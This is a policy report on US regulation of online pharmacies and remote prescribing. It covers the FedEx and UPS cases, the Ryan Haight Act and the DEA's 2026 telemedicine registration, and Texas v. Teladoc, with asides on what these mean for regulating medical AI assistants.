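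UPS settled next. Some of its employees had known from 2003 to 2010 that internet pharmacies were shipping drugs without valid prescriptions, but the company had no procedure for closing the pharmacies' accounts. UPS agreed to forfeit $40 million and introduce such a procedure, and in return prosecutors did not charge it (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *UPS Agrees To Forfeit $40 Million In Payments From Illicit Online Pharmacies*, 2013).

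FedEx refused to settle, and in July 2014 a grand jury indicted three of its companies for conspiring with two pharmacy organisations. The DEA's *FedEx Indicted For Its Role In Distributing Controlled Substances And Prescription Drugs* (2014) put the alleged gain at $820 million or more. According to the indictment, drivers in Kentucky, Tennessee and Virginia had reported that customers stopped their trucks to demand pills, and that some delivery addresses were car parks or empty houses where people sat waiting. FedEx allegedly responded by holding some of these parcels at its stations for collection. It also required its credit department to approve new online pharmacy accounts, because the government tended to shut such customers down while they still owed FedEx money.

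Before the trial, prosecutors lost most of the counts against two of the three companies because of a mistake in an agreement that extended the deadline for bringing charges, as the law firm DLA Piper (2016) explained. The trial opened on a Monday in June 2016, and that Friday prosecutors dropped the remaining charges without giving a reason.

FedEx had argued that it shipped what it believed were legal drugs from licensed pharmacies. Two DEA officials who dealt with the company were prepared to testify that they had never told it to stop serving any online pharmacy, according to CBS News' *Feds Abruptly Drop FedEx Drug Trafficking Case*. The judge, Charles Breyer, called FedEx "factually innocent" and said it had repeatedly asked the DEA to name customers who were shipping illegally so that it could drop them, but the agency had been unable or unwilling to do so (New Hampshire Public Radio,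 *Justice Department Drops Charge That FedEx Shipped For Illegal Pharmacies*, 2016). The chief prosecutor in San Francisco then ordered a review of why his office had brought the case, Lincoln Daily News (2016) reported.

The indictment alleged that FedEx knew which of its customers were breaking the law, not just that some were, since it had continued to ship for one organisation after the arrest of its head in 2003. No jury weighed that evidence. Google and UPS settled, so their cases also produced no court ruling on how much an intermediary has to know. The settlements did show that large companies would change their practices to avoid a trial.

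### Private lists of approved pharmacies

A company that wants to avoid illegal pharmacies needs a way to recognise them. In 2009, when it learned that it was under investigation, Google began to require pharmacies to be certified by the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP), which checks licences, visits premises and is strict about prescriptions based on online consultations.

Certification has since become a sizeable business. At the end of 2025, the association's digital pharmacy accreditation covered 88 companies, which together ran tens of thousands of pharmacies. NABP's *2025-2026 Report of the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy* (2026) also records 476 new accreditations and 424 renewals in a single year for "healthcare merchants", a category that lets sellers show banks and card networks that their business is legal. The government relies on this private work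 too, and DEA's *Safe Online Pharmacies* directs people who want to check a website to NABP's search tool.

NABP had less success with domain names. In 2015 it complained that a small number of registrars seemed to exist mainly to supply domain names to rogue pharmacies. ICANN, which accredits registrars, could have expelled them but had done little, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce. Some registrars did cooperate with LegitScript, but a seller could switch to another registrar.

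### Cheaper drugs from licensed pharmacies abroad

NABP did not certify Canadian online pharmacies, even well-run ones. After 2009, pharmacies with a Canadian licence that sold genuine drugs on a doctor's prescription could no longer advertise to Americans on Google, and neither could sites that sold counterfeits. Critics of the crackdown object to the use of the word "rogue" for both.

NABP's own figures give some idea of how many sites this might affect. In one review, it found 10,181 websites that did not comply with American pharmacy law, and 8,961 of them did not require a valid prescription. The other 1,220, or 12%, apparently did. This group would include the pharmacies that the critics defend, along with sites that broke other rules.

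Some support for imports came from people who pay for medicines. Several state and local governments arranged for residents, or for their employees and retirees, to buy from Canadian internet pharmacies. Consumer organisations ran bus trips to pharmacies across the border. In 2013 Maine allowed licensed pharmacies in Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand to post drugs to its residents for personal use without a Maine licence. A federal court struck the law down in 2015.

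Sellers, who have an obvious interest in the argument, make it too. Levchenko and colleagues reported that spammers commonly believed they met a real need in the West and that Western governments were mainly protecting their own markets. This view was also popular in many of the countries where the sellers' banks were, and the sales were not clearly illegal there. The researchers therefore thought that having American banks refuse payments to those banks was more practical than asking the foreign banks to drop the sellers.

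The Justice Department replies that the FDA cannot vouch for drugs it has not approved, and that Canadian regulators do not supervise what Canadian pharmacies send to Americans. In 2005 the FDA found that 85% of the drugs it ordered from supposedly Canadian websites came from 27 other countries, and that some were counterfeit. That finding is good evidence against trusting a website's claim to be Canadian, but weaker evidence against pharmacies whose Canadian licences someone has checked.

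Opponents of overseas pharmacies also have interests at stake. Drug manufacturers gain when Americans cannot buy the same product for less abroad, and some used the trademark complaints. NABP represents the boards that license American pharmacies and runs the accreditation programme that Google adopted. These interests do not make their safety concerns false, but a patient who cannot afford the American price may go without treatment when a reliable foreign pharmacy closes, and counts of websites removed do not measure that.

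### The trade in 2025 and 2026

The number of illegal online pharmacies has barely changed since 2014. In January 2025, the US Trade Representative estimated that 96% of the world's roughly 35,000 online pharmacies were breaking the law, Fortune (2025) reported. That is about 33,600 illegal sites, compared with LegitScript's count of 36,000 in 2014, though the two counts may have used different methods.

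Operation Pangea still runs every year. Its 2021 campaign removed 113,020 web links, which INTERPOL called a record. In 2025 police took down about 13,000 websites and accounts and arrested nearly 800 people, according to Euronews (2025). The latest campaign, in March 2026, involved 90 countries and territories. INTERPOL's *Global crackdown on illicit pharmaceuticals sees USD 15.5 million in seizures* (2026) lists 269 arrests, 6.42 million doses seized, and about 5,700 websites, social media pages, channels and bots disrupted. These totals mix links, sites and accounts, so the fall from 113,020 to 5,700 doesn't show the trade has shrunk.

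European authorities have put more effort into prosecutions. An operation from April to November 2025 led to the prosecution of more than 3,350 people in 30 countries and the seizure of medicines and doping substances worth over €33 million, as Wahl (2026) reports in *Successful Crackdown on Pharmaceutical Crime (Operation SHIELD VI)*.

Bad medical advice now creates some of the demand. In 2026 INTERPOL reported a sharp rise in seizures of ivermectin, a drug for parasites, and fenbendazole, a dewormer approved only for animals. People were promoting both online as cancer treatments, despite warnings from health authorities. Criminals were also selling imitations of the new weight-loss drugs for as little as $10, and some contained sibutramine, which many countries have banned because of its links to heart attacks and strokes.

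A company that sells a medical AI assistant also relies on intermediaries. An app store can remove the product, a card network can stop processing its subscription payments, the firm that supplies the underlying model can cut off access, and a pharmacy can refuse to fill its prescriptions. The FedEx case suggests that regulators would first have to tell these companies which assistants are illegal. None of them can stop a person from using a free open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, if it is already running on a home computer and only gives advice.

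## The Ryan Haight Act and the in-person examination, 2008 to 2026

Ryan Haight died at 18 of an overdose of Vicodin, an opioid painkiller he had obtained from an online pharmacy. The doctor who prescribed it had never examined him in person. In 2008 Congress passed the Ryan Haight Online Pharmacy Consumer Protection Act, which required clinicians to examine patients in person before prescribing them controlled substances online. The Act also provided for a permit, the special registration, that would let some clinicians prescribe without the examination. The DEA did not create the permit until December 2026.

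### One examination, at any time

The Act bans dispensing a controlled substance over the internet without a valid prescription. DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), the rule that finally created the permit, gives the definition of "valid". The prescription must have a legitimate medical purpose, as federal rules already required, and the prescriber must have conducted "at least 1 in-person medical evaluation of the patient".

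This made prosecution simpler. In the 1999 Maryland case, the authorities had to rely on the state's examination rule. Under the Act, a missing examination violates federal law, whatever the state requires.

A single in-person examination, however, lets a doctor prescribe to that patient remotely for an unlimited time, according to the *Fourth Temporary Extension of COVID-19 Telemedicine Flexibilities for Prescription of Controlled Medications* (2025), issued by DEA and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The examination can have concerned a different complaint. A psychiatrist who saw a man about insomnia in 2010 could start him on a stimulant by video in 2019, provided the prescription was otherwise proper, but a psychiatrist who had never met him in person could not, even after an hour with him on video. A doctor who temporarily covers for a colleague may rely on the colleague's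 examination.

The rule is therefore easy to check, but it says little about whether the prescriber knows enough to choose a particular drug.

### Seven exceptions and the patient at home

The Senate committee that reported on the Ryan Haight bill wrote that it did not intend to restrict legitimate telemedicine, according to DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2025), the proposal that preceded the final rule. The Act accordingly lists seven situations in which a practitioner may prescribe a controlled substance remotely without ever having examined the patient in person.

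| Exception | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Hospital or clinic | The patient is in a facility with a DEA registration |
| Second practitioner | A practitioner with a DEA registration is physically with the patient |
| Indian Health Service | The prescriber works for the service or for a tribe under contract, and has a special designation |
| Public health emergency | The health secretary has declared an emergency |
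| Special registration | The prescriber holds the permit |
| Veterans' medical emergency | A Veterans Affairs practitioner must act at once for a patient who cannot reach its facilities, and may prescribe for up to five days |
| Joint rule | DEA and HHS have agreed that the circumstances are safe |

The first two describe telehealth as it often worked in 2008. The patient went to a local clinic and sat with a nurse or doctor while a specialist appeared on a screen. The DEA calls the local clinician a "telepresenter". The Act required somebody with a DEA registration to be at the patient's end of the call.

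Suppose a woman in a rural county with no psychiatrist wanted video treatment at home for attention deficit disorder, for which the usual drugs are Schedule II stimulants. She would have to travel to see a psychiatrist once or attend her video appointments at a registered clinic. Unless she was a veteran in an emergency or a patient of the Indian Health Service, the remaining exceptions depended on an emergency declaration or on regulations that did not exist.

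Like her, about 111 million Americans lived in areas short of mental health providers in September 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Special Registration for Telemedicine*. The special registration could have helped them because it didn't require a clinic or a second practitioner.

### What the Act did to American websites

The Act targeted websites like the one that supplied Haight, and its effect on them is difficult to isolate. When GAO surveyed online pharmacies in 2000, only nine of the 54 sites that prescribed from a questionnaire were overseas. In 2014 it told Congress that most rogue internet pharmacies operated from abroad. One would expect this shift if the Act had made the business too risky for people within reach of American prosecutors.

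But the two findings cover different kinds of sites, and many of those sites sold Viagra and other drugs that the Act does not apply to. The foreign trade could also have grown without any American site closing. And between 2008 and 2014, search engines, card networks and shippers came under pressure to drop illegal sellers. These figures cannot show how much of the change the Act caused.

### The permit that nobody could apply for

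The Act required the Attorney General to write regulations for the special registration but set no deadline. In April 2009 the DEA, acting for the Attorney General, announced that it would issue a separate rule. Nine years later it had not issued the rule, and practitioners had no way to apply for the registration.

Congress tried again in 2018. In June, the House passed a bill by voice vote that gave the agency one year to issue a rule. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that carrying out the bill would cost less than $500,000 over five years. The deadline became law that October as part of a larger act on opioid addiction, but the agency had not issued a rule when the deadline arrived in October 2019.

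The work was harder than the cost estimate suggests. The statute allows the permit only in "limited circumstances" and only for practitioners with a "legitimate need", so the DEA had to decide which doctors needed to prescribe to patients they had not examined in person. If it was too generous, it might readmit the sellers Congress meant to exclude. This difficulty may explain some of the delay, but patients had no way around the rule while the agency decided.

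### The waiver and its four extensions

The pandemic made another exception available. The health secretary had declared a public health emergency on 31 January 2020, and in two letters that March the DEA allowed practitioners to prescribe drugs in Schedules II to V by video without a prior in-person examination. Practitioners could prescribe some opioid addiction medicines after only a telephone call.

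| Issued | Measure | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | DEA letters | With the public health emergency |
| May 2023 | First extension | 11 November 2023, or a year later for patients who already had a remote prescriber by then |
| October 2023 | Second extension | 31 December 2024 |
| November 2024 | Third extension | 31 December 2025 |
| December 2025 | Fourth extension | 31 December 2026 |

The emergency ended in May 2023, so the DEA and HHS needed another legal basis for the extensions. They used the last of the seven exceptions, which lets them approve other circumstances by joint rule. They had already proposed permanent rules under this exception in March 2023 and received 38,369 comments, with many commenters asking for changes. After two days of public hearings with about 58 speakers that September, the DEA decided to return to the special registration.

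By the time of the fourth extension, the Drug Enforcement Administration could hardly let the pre-pandemic rule return. The extension, which came out on the day the third expired, cites unpublished data on 44.6 million prescriptions for controlled substances that 258 healthcare organisations issued in 2024. More than 7 million of them, about 16%, went to patients whom the prescriber had not examined in person. People in the field called a sudden return to the old rule the "telemedicine cliff".

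### The proposal of January 2025

In January 2025 the DEA proposed three kinds of special registration: one for clinicians who prescribe drugs in Schedules III to V, one for certain specialists who also prescribe Schedule II drugs, and one for the online companies that connect patients with prescribers.

The last was the most ambitious. DEA argued that these companies do more than supply software. They advertise for patients, match them with clinicians they employ or contract with, and often own the system the two use to meet. The agency was concerned that some companies rewarded clinicians for prescribing controlled substances or determined which drugs they prescribed. Clinicians had also reported losing access to their patients' records when they left a company. In June 2024, authorities had arrested two executives of one telehealth company over its stimulant prescriptions.

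The DEA justified the plan using the Controlled Substances Act, which defines a "practitioner" to include pharmacies, hospitals and other persons with official permission to dispense, and defines "dispensing" to include prescribing. The agency reasoned that a company central to remote prescribing could therefore be a practitioner, even if it never wrote a prescription or handled drugs. The plan would have exempted hospitals, clinics, insurers and local practices.

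Under this theory, a company would first have needed an ordinary DEA registration, which depends on a state licence to dispense controlled substances. It is not clear what licence a state would give a business that handles advertising, appointments and video calls. The DEA also proposed to charge companies much more than clinicians. A company would have paid $888 for its special registration and another $888 for each state, or $45,288 every three years to cover all fifty. A clinician would have paid $888 plus $50 per state.

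The DEA justified tighter controls on clinicians by citing a 2021 survey in which 75% of physicians felt that telemedicine limited their ability to judge whether patients were misusing prescription drugs. Quest Diagnostics, a laboratory company, sponsored the survey, and the agency acknowledged that the company might favour in-person care. The figure reflects physicians' impressions and does not measure how often they missed such misuse.

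### The rule of December 2026

The DEA received 6,475 comments on the proposal and published the final rule on 2 December 2026. The rule creates two registrations. The Telemedicine Prescribing Registration covers Schedules III to V, which include sedatives such as Xanax and the addiction medicine buprenorphine. The Advanced Telemedicine Prescribing Registration adds Schedule II, which includes stimulants and the stronger opioids.

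Seven specialties qualify for the advanced registration: psychiatry, hospice care, palliative care, long-term care, paediatrics, neurology and oncology. In its proposal, the DEA justified most of this list by citing the shortage of psychiatrists and the needs of patients who have particular trouble reaching a doctor, such as people dying at home. It added oncology after receiving comments. *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* (Kuntz, 2026) explains that nurse practitioners and physician assistants can qualify if they are certified in the specialty. Those who aren't certified need a formal agreement with a physician who has the advanced registration.

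A clinician with either registration also needs a State Telemedicine Registration for each state where patients are located, at $55 per state every three years. Despite the name, the DEA issues it, and the laws of both the clinician's state and the patient's state still apply.

Before prescribing, the clinician must check prescription drug monitoring programs, the state databases that record which controlled substances a patient has received. The rule requires checks in:

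- the state where the patient is
- the state where the clinician is
- every state that has a data-sharing agreement with either of them
- any other state where the clinician has reason to believe the patient could fill the prescription

The last item might include a neighbouring state or one where the patient spends the winter. The clinician can often learn of these states only by asking the patient. A patient with a second supplier in another state has a reason not to mention that state, so the check works least well on the patients it is meant to catch.

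Four of the proposal's main restrictions are missing from the final rule.

The 50% cap would have required clinicians to write fewer than half of their Schedule II prescriptions remotely. A psychiatrist who wrote 60 remotely would have needed to write at least 61 others, so the cap would have ruled out video-only practices.

The same-state rule would have required clinicians to be in the patient's state to prescribe a Schedule II drug. A psychiatrist in Ohio could not have prescribed a stimulant to a patient in Kentucky, even with a licence in both states.

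After three years, clinicians would have had to check the databases of all fifty states and of any territories and districts that keep one. The DEA had hoped that a system for nationwide checks would exist by then. After reading the comments and reviewing state law, it concluded that the requirement was impracticable.

**The registration of platforms.** The agency is no longer pursuing this "at this time", which leaves it free to return to the idea.

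### A psychiatrist with patients in ten states

A hypothetical psychiatrist in Ohio treats attention deficit disorder by video. She has patients in Ohio and nine other states, has never met most of them in person, and holds an ordinary DEA registration only in Ohio.

She needs a medical licence, or some other legal permission to practise, in all ten states, but she does not need an office in each. She also needs the advanced special registration, because stimulants are in Schedule II. The final rule requires a State Telemedicine Registration for every state where she treats patients this way, which comes to $550. However, in its announcement of the rule, DEA (2026) describes these registrations as covering states where the clinician has no conventional DEA registration. On that reading, she can leave out Ohio and pay $495. If the special registration costs the $888 that the DEA proposed in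 2025, her total for three years is either $1,383 or $1,438, which is less than $500 a year.

Her duties begin in stages:

1. The rule takes effect on 1 January 2027, but she can continue under the terms of the old waiver until 15 August 2027.
2. The DEA expects to open applications around 15 June 2027. If she applies by 15 August, she can keep prescribing while the agency considers her application. That gives her about two months.
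3. From 1 January 2028, her prescriptions must carry a telemedicine registration number with a suffix for the state, and she must keep a record of each patient's identification in the patient's chart. Pharmacies must start reporting the prescriptions they fill.
4. From 2032, she must report to the DEA every year on her own prescriptions under the registration.

The fees are probably the smallest part of the burden. To treat a patient in Kentucky who spends winters in Florida, the clinician has to check the databases of Ohio, Kentucky and Florida, plus those of every state that shares data with Ohio or Kentucky. She also has to keep up with ten sets of state law. If one of her states is Alabama, the federal permit may be of little use there because the state has its own rule on in-person visits. Once she has examined a patient herself, she no longer needs the special registration to treat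 them.

### Reactions

Doctors' and telehealth groups mostly welcomed the rule. ATA Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, called it a landmark and counted the four dropped restrictions among its successes. In *DEA strikes balance in telemedicine rule for controlled substances*, the American Medical Association praised the rule for dropping the cap and the nationwide check, adding oncologists, and letting patients prove their identity with photo ID not issued by a government.

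The American Psychiatric Association had warned that the 50% cap "could lead to significant disruptions in patient care", according to Psychiatric News' *New Rule Allows Controlled Substance Prescribing Via Telehealth—Permanently* (2026). ABHW (2026), the trade association for health insurers that cover mental health treatment, also supported the new permit. All of these groups represent those who provide or pay for care, and most had asked for looser terms. Some public commenters had the opposite concern, that clinicians would overprescribe stimulants.

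ATA Action still objects that primary care doctors cannot get the advanced registration, so a family doctor who treats attention deficit disorder will not be able to prescribe stimulants to a patient seen only by video. The group also thinks the duty to check any state where a patient "could" fill a prescription is too open-ended, and it expects some states to enforce stricter rules of their own.

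It also criticizes the DEA for declining to tell pharmacists which features of a remote prescription should make them suspicious, or to protect those who fill one in good faith. This complaint may matter most to patients, because pharmacists share legal responsibility for the controlled substances they dispense, and cautious ones may turn away patients whose prescriptions are lawful.

If legislators ban AI prescribing and leave a regulator to write the exceptions later, those exceptions could take years. The DEA took eighteen years to write this exception and missed Congress's deadline by seven years. The final rule also puts the duties on clinicians. A company could therefore use a medical AI assistant to recruit patients, interview them and draft prescriptions for controlled substances, and only the clinician who signed the prescriptions would need a special registration.

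## Texas against Teladoc: a state medical board's examination rule

Teladoc's doctors did not prescribe controlled substances, so the Ryan Haight Act did not apply to them, and Texas could decide for itself whether they had to examine its residents before prescribing. From 2011 the Texas Medical Board tried to require such an examination. The board knew who these doctors were and had licensed them, so it did not face the difficulties that had frustrated boards in 1999. The dispute was over whether the board, most of whose members were practising doctors, had a good enough reason for its rule.

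### A doctor on the telephone

Teladoc, founded in 2002, had about 700 doctors and 11 million patients by 2015, according to Insurance Journal's *Court Order Puts Texas Remote Medical Treatment Rule on Hold* (2015). About 2.4 million of the patients were in Texas. Most people joined through an employer that paid a subscription fee for each member. In *Teladoc, Inc., et al. v. Texas Medical Board, et al* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas describes how the service worked:

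1. The patient set up an account with a medical history and, if they wished, photographs and records.
2. When ill, the patient asked for a consultation through the website or a toll-free number.
3. A doctor accepted the request, read the file and telephoned the patient.
4. The doctor gave advice, prescribed a drug, or sent the patient to a clinic or emergency room.
5. The doctor added notes to the file, which the patient could have forwarded to their regular doctor. Only about a third did.

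The websites of 1999 had sold Viagra and diet pills to customers who had only filled out a form. Teladoc's doctors prescribed neither and spoke to every patient, but they did not examine anyone, and in Texas they worked only by telephone.

### Four attempts at a rule

A 2003 board rule required doctors to reach a diagnosis through "acceptable medical practices such as patient history, mental status examination, physical examination" and suitable tests. The board came to treat the physical examination as compulsory, although "such as" normally introduces examples.

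| Date | What the board did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | Required a physical examination before treatment by video | Teladoc stopped offering video in Texas |
| June 2011 | Told Teladoc by letter that the 2003 rule required a face-to-face examination | A state court blocked this reading in July 2011, and an appeals court rejected it in December 2014 |
| January 2015 | Issued an emergency rule requiring a face-to-face visit | A state court suspended the rule and found no imminent danger to the public |
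| April 2015 | Adopted a similar rule through the normal procedure | A federal court blocked it in May 2015 |

The appeals court held that the letter had in effect replaced "such as" with "including", which amended the rule without the required procedure.

The 2010 rule led Teladoc to keep its telephone calls and give up video, even though video would have shown its doctors more. The rule defined telemedicine as care in which the doctor could see and hear the patient, so telephone calls fell outside it. For care that met the definition, the patient had to be at a site staffed by a licensed health professional, which ruled out private homes. The board later agreed to accept a home that had the equipment for an adequate physical examination, but few homes would have had it.

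### When a licensing board can break antitrust law

Teladoc and two of its doctors sued in April 2015 under the Sherman Act, the federal law against agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. They argued that a group of practising doctors had agreed to shut out a cheaper competitor. They also alleged that complaints from Texas doctors about competition had prompted the 2011 letter.

A state agency would usually have been immune from such a suit. Since 1943 the US Supreme Court has held that the Sherman Act does not restrict the states' own policies, even those that limit competition. But two months before Teladoc sued, the court narrowed this immunity in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015).

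Six of the North Carolina board's eight members had to be practising dentists, and other dentists elected them. Starting around 2003, non-dentists offered teeth whitening at lower prices. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the prices and rarely about harm to customers. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering the newcomers to stop, and in many of them it warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. It also suggested that shopping malls evict the newcomers. The campaign drove them out of the market. No elected official had approved it, and state law did not specify whether whitening was dentistry.

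By six votes to three, the court held that when active members of a profession control the board that regulates it, the board is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor has to meet four conditions:

- It reviews the substance of the decision as well as the procedure.
- It has the power to veto or change the decision.
- It actually makes a decision, since the mere possibility of review is not enough.
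- It does not itself compete in the market.

The majority accepted that professionals bring valuable expertise to their boards and did not accuse the dentists of bad faith. It worried that people in their position can confuse their own interests with the public's without noticing.

Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, pointed out that states had staffed medical and dental boards with practitioners since before the Sherman Act existed. He agreed that licensing often serves the profession, but thought this had never affected immunity. The 1943 case had protected a California programme designed to benefit raisin growers. He also predicted that courts would struggle to decide which agencies were too close to the industry they regulated.

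### The evidence about telephone care

Judge Robert Pitman blocked the Texas rule on 29 May 2015, five days before it was due to take effect. The board had chosen not to claim immunity at that stage, so he weighed the harm to competition against the board's only justification, that the rule would improve care.

Teladoc showed that a consultation typically cost $40, compared with an average of $145 for a visit to a doctor and $1,957 for a visit to an emergency room. The emergency room figure is a poor comparison because many emergency patients could not be treated by telephone. Teladoc also presented evidence that Texas was short of doctors and that about half of Teladoc's patients had no regular doctor.

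The board relied mainly on statements from doctors. One said that when a patient has shoulder pain but no recent injury, nobody can diagnose it without seeing the patient. Another said a Teladoc doctor had given a patient antibiotic ear drops for ear pain, and a physical examination later revealed a sinus infection. Teladoc responded with a case in which a doctor recognised the early stages of a heart attack over the telephone and sent the patient to an emergency room. Neither side's examples could show how often such cases occurred.

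The board also cited a 2014 study by Lori Uscher-Pines and Ateev Mehrotra of how people covered by a large public employer in California used Teladoc. It said the study had found that telephone consultations could lead to misdiagnosis and more follow-up care. Mehrotra told the court that these were hypotheses from the study's introduction. For the three conditions that Teladoc treated most often, the data pointed the other way:

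| First contact | Led to follow-up care |
|---|---|
| Teladoc call | 6% |
| Visit to a doctor's office | 13% |
| Visit to an emergency room | 20% |

These figures are evidence against the board's claim, but they do not prove that the telephone diagnoses were right. According to the board's summary of the study, Teladoc's users were younger and healthier than other patients, so more of them may have recovered no matter what the doctor did. Patients without a regular doctor may also be less likely to seek a second opinion. Teladoc submitted another study, of Home Depot employees, which found that Teladoc users had fewer follow-up visits and hospital stays within 7 and 30 days.

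Pitman concluded that the board had offered only anecdotes. The board could already discipline any Texas-licensed doctor who gave substandard care, including Teladoc's. It also let on-call doctors treat one another's patients by telephone, and one doctor testified that he had done this without access to the patients' electronic records. However, the order was preliminary and held only that Teladoc was likely to win. Much of the evidence also came from Teladoc, which earned 23% of its revenue in Texas.

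### Who supervised the board

The board then claimed immunity and asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas to dismiss the case. In December 2015 the court rejected the claim because none of the oversight the board described met the Supreme Court's conditions.

| Oversight the board cited | Why it fell short |
|---|---|
| Courts could strike down its rules | They asked only whether the board had exceeded its legal powers or skipped a procedure |
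| Courts heard appeals from doctors it disciplined | They deferred to the board and could not modify its decisions |
| The legislature periodically reviewed the agency | The last review was in 2005 and did not allow a veto of individual rules |
| Legislative committees received proposed rules | They could comment but not veto |

Teladoc also argued that the rule discriminated against doctors in other states, in breach of the dormant commerce clause. One of the two doctors who sued, Kyon Hood, lived in Virginia and held a Texas licence. The board replied that the rule would inconvenience a doctor in San Antonio with a patient in Dallas as much as a doctor in Oklahoma City. The injunction did not depend on the commerce clause claim.

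The board appealed in January 2016, with support from the American Medical Association, the Texas Medical Association and the Federation of State Medical Boards. That September, the U.S. Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission opposed the board in their *Brief for the United States and the Federal Trade Commission*. They argued that the appeal was premature and that no disinterested official had reviewed the rules, but took no position on whether the rules broke antitrust law.

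The board had argued that its members might be specialists who did not compete with Teladoc. The agencies replied that practising doctors in any specialty may want to protect office-based medicine from remote competitors. By Teladoc's count, 12 of the 14 members who voted for the 2015 rule were active physicians.

The board then withdrew its appeal. JD Supra reported that Teladoc did not object, but told the court that the board had called the withdrawal "purely strategic" at a meeting. The appeals court therefore never decided how closely a state must supervise its medical board.

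### The 2017 law

The Texas legislature ended the dispute in May 2017. According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2017), the new law removed the medical board's power to require a face-to-face consultation before a doctor treated a new patient remotely. The legislature could have imposed an examination rule itself without antitrust risk, because state statutes are automatically immune.

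Under the Texas Occupations Code's *Telemedicine and Telehealth* (2017), a remote doctor must meet the standard of care that would apply in person, and no state agency may set a higher one. For a new patient, the doctor can use:

- live video
- images or medical records sent in advance, with or without a telephone call
- another audiovisual method that allows the doctor to meet the same standard

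The doctor must obtain and use the information that the standard of care requires, whatever the method. Suppose a woman sends a photograph of a rash and a doctor calls her. The doctor can prescribe if a clinic doctor would have needed only to look at the rash and ask questions. If a man calls about his shoulder and a clinic doctor would have had to move the joint, the telephone doctor must send him to someone who can. A call to a stranger without any images or records does not meet this requirement, so it mattered that Teladoc's doctors read a file first.

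The law also addressed the board's complaint that telephone consultations scattered patients' records. If the patient agrees, the remote doctor must send a report to the patient's regular doctor within 72 hours.

Doctors still could not use the new rules to prescribe abortion drugs, the chapter did not cover mental health services, and insurers did not have to pay for care provided only by telephone. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the board's later rules barred doctors from prescribing controlled drugs remotely for chronic pain unless other law permitted it. The FTC voted 2–0 to close its separate investigation of the board because the law overrode the board's earlier restrictions.

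The board lost a rule that was easy to enforce. To discipline a remote doctor, it now has to show that the care fell below the standard expected in a clinic.

### Later studies of antibiotics

Antibiotic prescribing is a better measure of quality than follow-up visits. Viruses cause most acute respiratory infections, and antibiotics do not work against viruses, so researchers can look for unnecessary prescriptions. Mehrotra testified in 2015 that doctors often prescribed antibiotics improperly even after seeing patients in person.

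*Antibiotic prescribing for acute respiratory infections* covers 3,046,538 consultations with a national telehealth provider from January 2019 to October 2021. The doctors prescribed antibiotics in 44% of them. The study has no in-person group for comparison.

*Primary Care Telemedicine vs In-Person Antibiotic Prescribing for Pediatric Respiratory Tract Infections* does make that comparison, for children at 694 primary care clinics. Doctors prescribed antibiotics in 34.6% of remote visits and 46.8% of in-person visits, and the remote visits did not lead to more follow-up. Clinics may have seen the sicker children in person, which would explain some of the gap.

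Companies like Teladoc did less well. *Antibiotic Receipt for Pediatric Telemedicine Visits With Primary Care vs Direct-to-Consumer Vendors* (Wittman, Hoberman, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2024) studied 27,686 children treated remotely for respiratory infections. Those who saw a commercial telehealth company were more likely to receive antibiotics than those who saw a primary care practice, and more likely to need another visit or an antibiotic within two weeks. Since both groups had remote visits, distance alone cannot explain the difference. The companies' doctors may have known less about the children, or the two groups of children may have differed.

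The treatment matched the stated diagnosis about equally often in both groups, but the companies' doctors made more diagnoses that called for antibiotics. The match rate doesn't show whether those diagnoses were right. If a doctor who cannot look into a child's ear wrongly diagnoses a bacterial infection, the antibiotic still matches the diagnosis.

Other research is mixed. The review *Uses of Virtual Care in Primary Care* found four studies in which remote doctors prescribed antibiotics at similar or lower rates than doctors who saw patients in person, and one in which they prescribed more. It also describes an analysis of insurance claims from matched patients, in which commercial telehealth companies prescribed them at higher rates than urgent care clinics or patients' usual practices.

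Commercial pressure may contribute. *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* found that adults with respiratory infections were more likely to give a doctor five stars if they received a prescription. A company that ranks or pays its doctors by such ratings gives them a reason to prescribe.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the Texas law, but they give the board a better argument than it had in 2015. Its rule would have placed a heavier burden on companies whose doctors had never met the patient than on practices that already knew the patient, and the companies had worse results. Still, a state could address concerns about antibiotics by auditing prescriptions, which would keep the service open to people without a regular doctor.

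Medical boards have the expertise to judge AI assistants but also an interest in keeping them out. A board that objects to one, as Utah's has, should therefore support its case with evidence, such as rates of follow-up and unnecessary prescriptions. If practising doctors control the board, an official with no stake in the market should review any ban.

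## What happened to patients when the examination rule was suspended

After the DEA suspended the federal in-person examination requirement in March 2020, researchers studied the results mainly for buprenorphine, which treats opioid addiction, and for the stimulants that treat attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Patients who received buprenorphine care through telehealth did about as well as other patients, or better. Stimulant patients who used telehealth developed addictions slightly more often than other stimulant patients, but differences in mental health between the two groups seem to explain most of the gap.

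### A change that came everywhere at once

The suspension was a natural experiment, a change that researchers did not arrange but can still learn from. They cannot make the ideal comparison, between states where the rule changed and states where it did not, because the DEA suspended it in every state in the same month.

Much else changed at about the same time. Clinics closed or saw fewer people, and US overdose deaths rose by about 30% between 2019 and 2020. In January 2020 Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older and disabled people, began paying for treatment at opioid treatment programs, the clinics that dispense methadone. During the pandemic those clinics could also send patients home with more doses. In 2023 the government stopped requiring clinicians to get special permission to prescribe buprenorphine for addiction. *The Effect of Federal Policy Changes on Buprenorphine Prescribing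 in Massachusetts* (2025) points out that this change complicates any study of later years.

Many telehealth prescriptions would also have been legal under the old rule, which required only one in-person examination at any time in the past. *Tele-Buprenorphine Initiations for Opioid Use Disorder Without In-Person Relationships* (McGinty, Ge and colleagues, 2025) examined insurance claims for 228,598 new courses of buprenorphine between March 2020 and November 2022. Clinicians started 22,601 of them (9.9%) by telehealth. Only 6,313 of those telehealth courses went to patients who had not seen that clinician in person during the previous two years.

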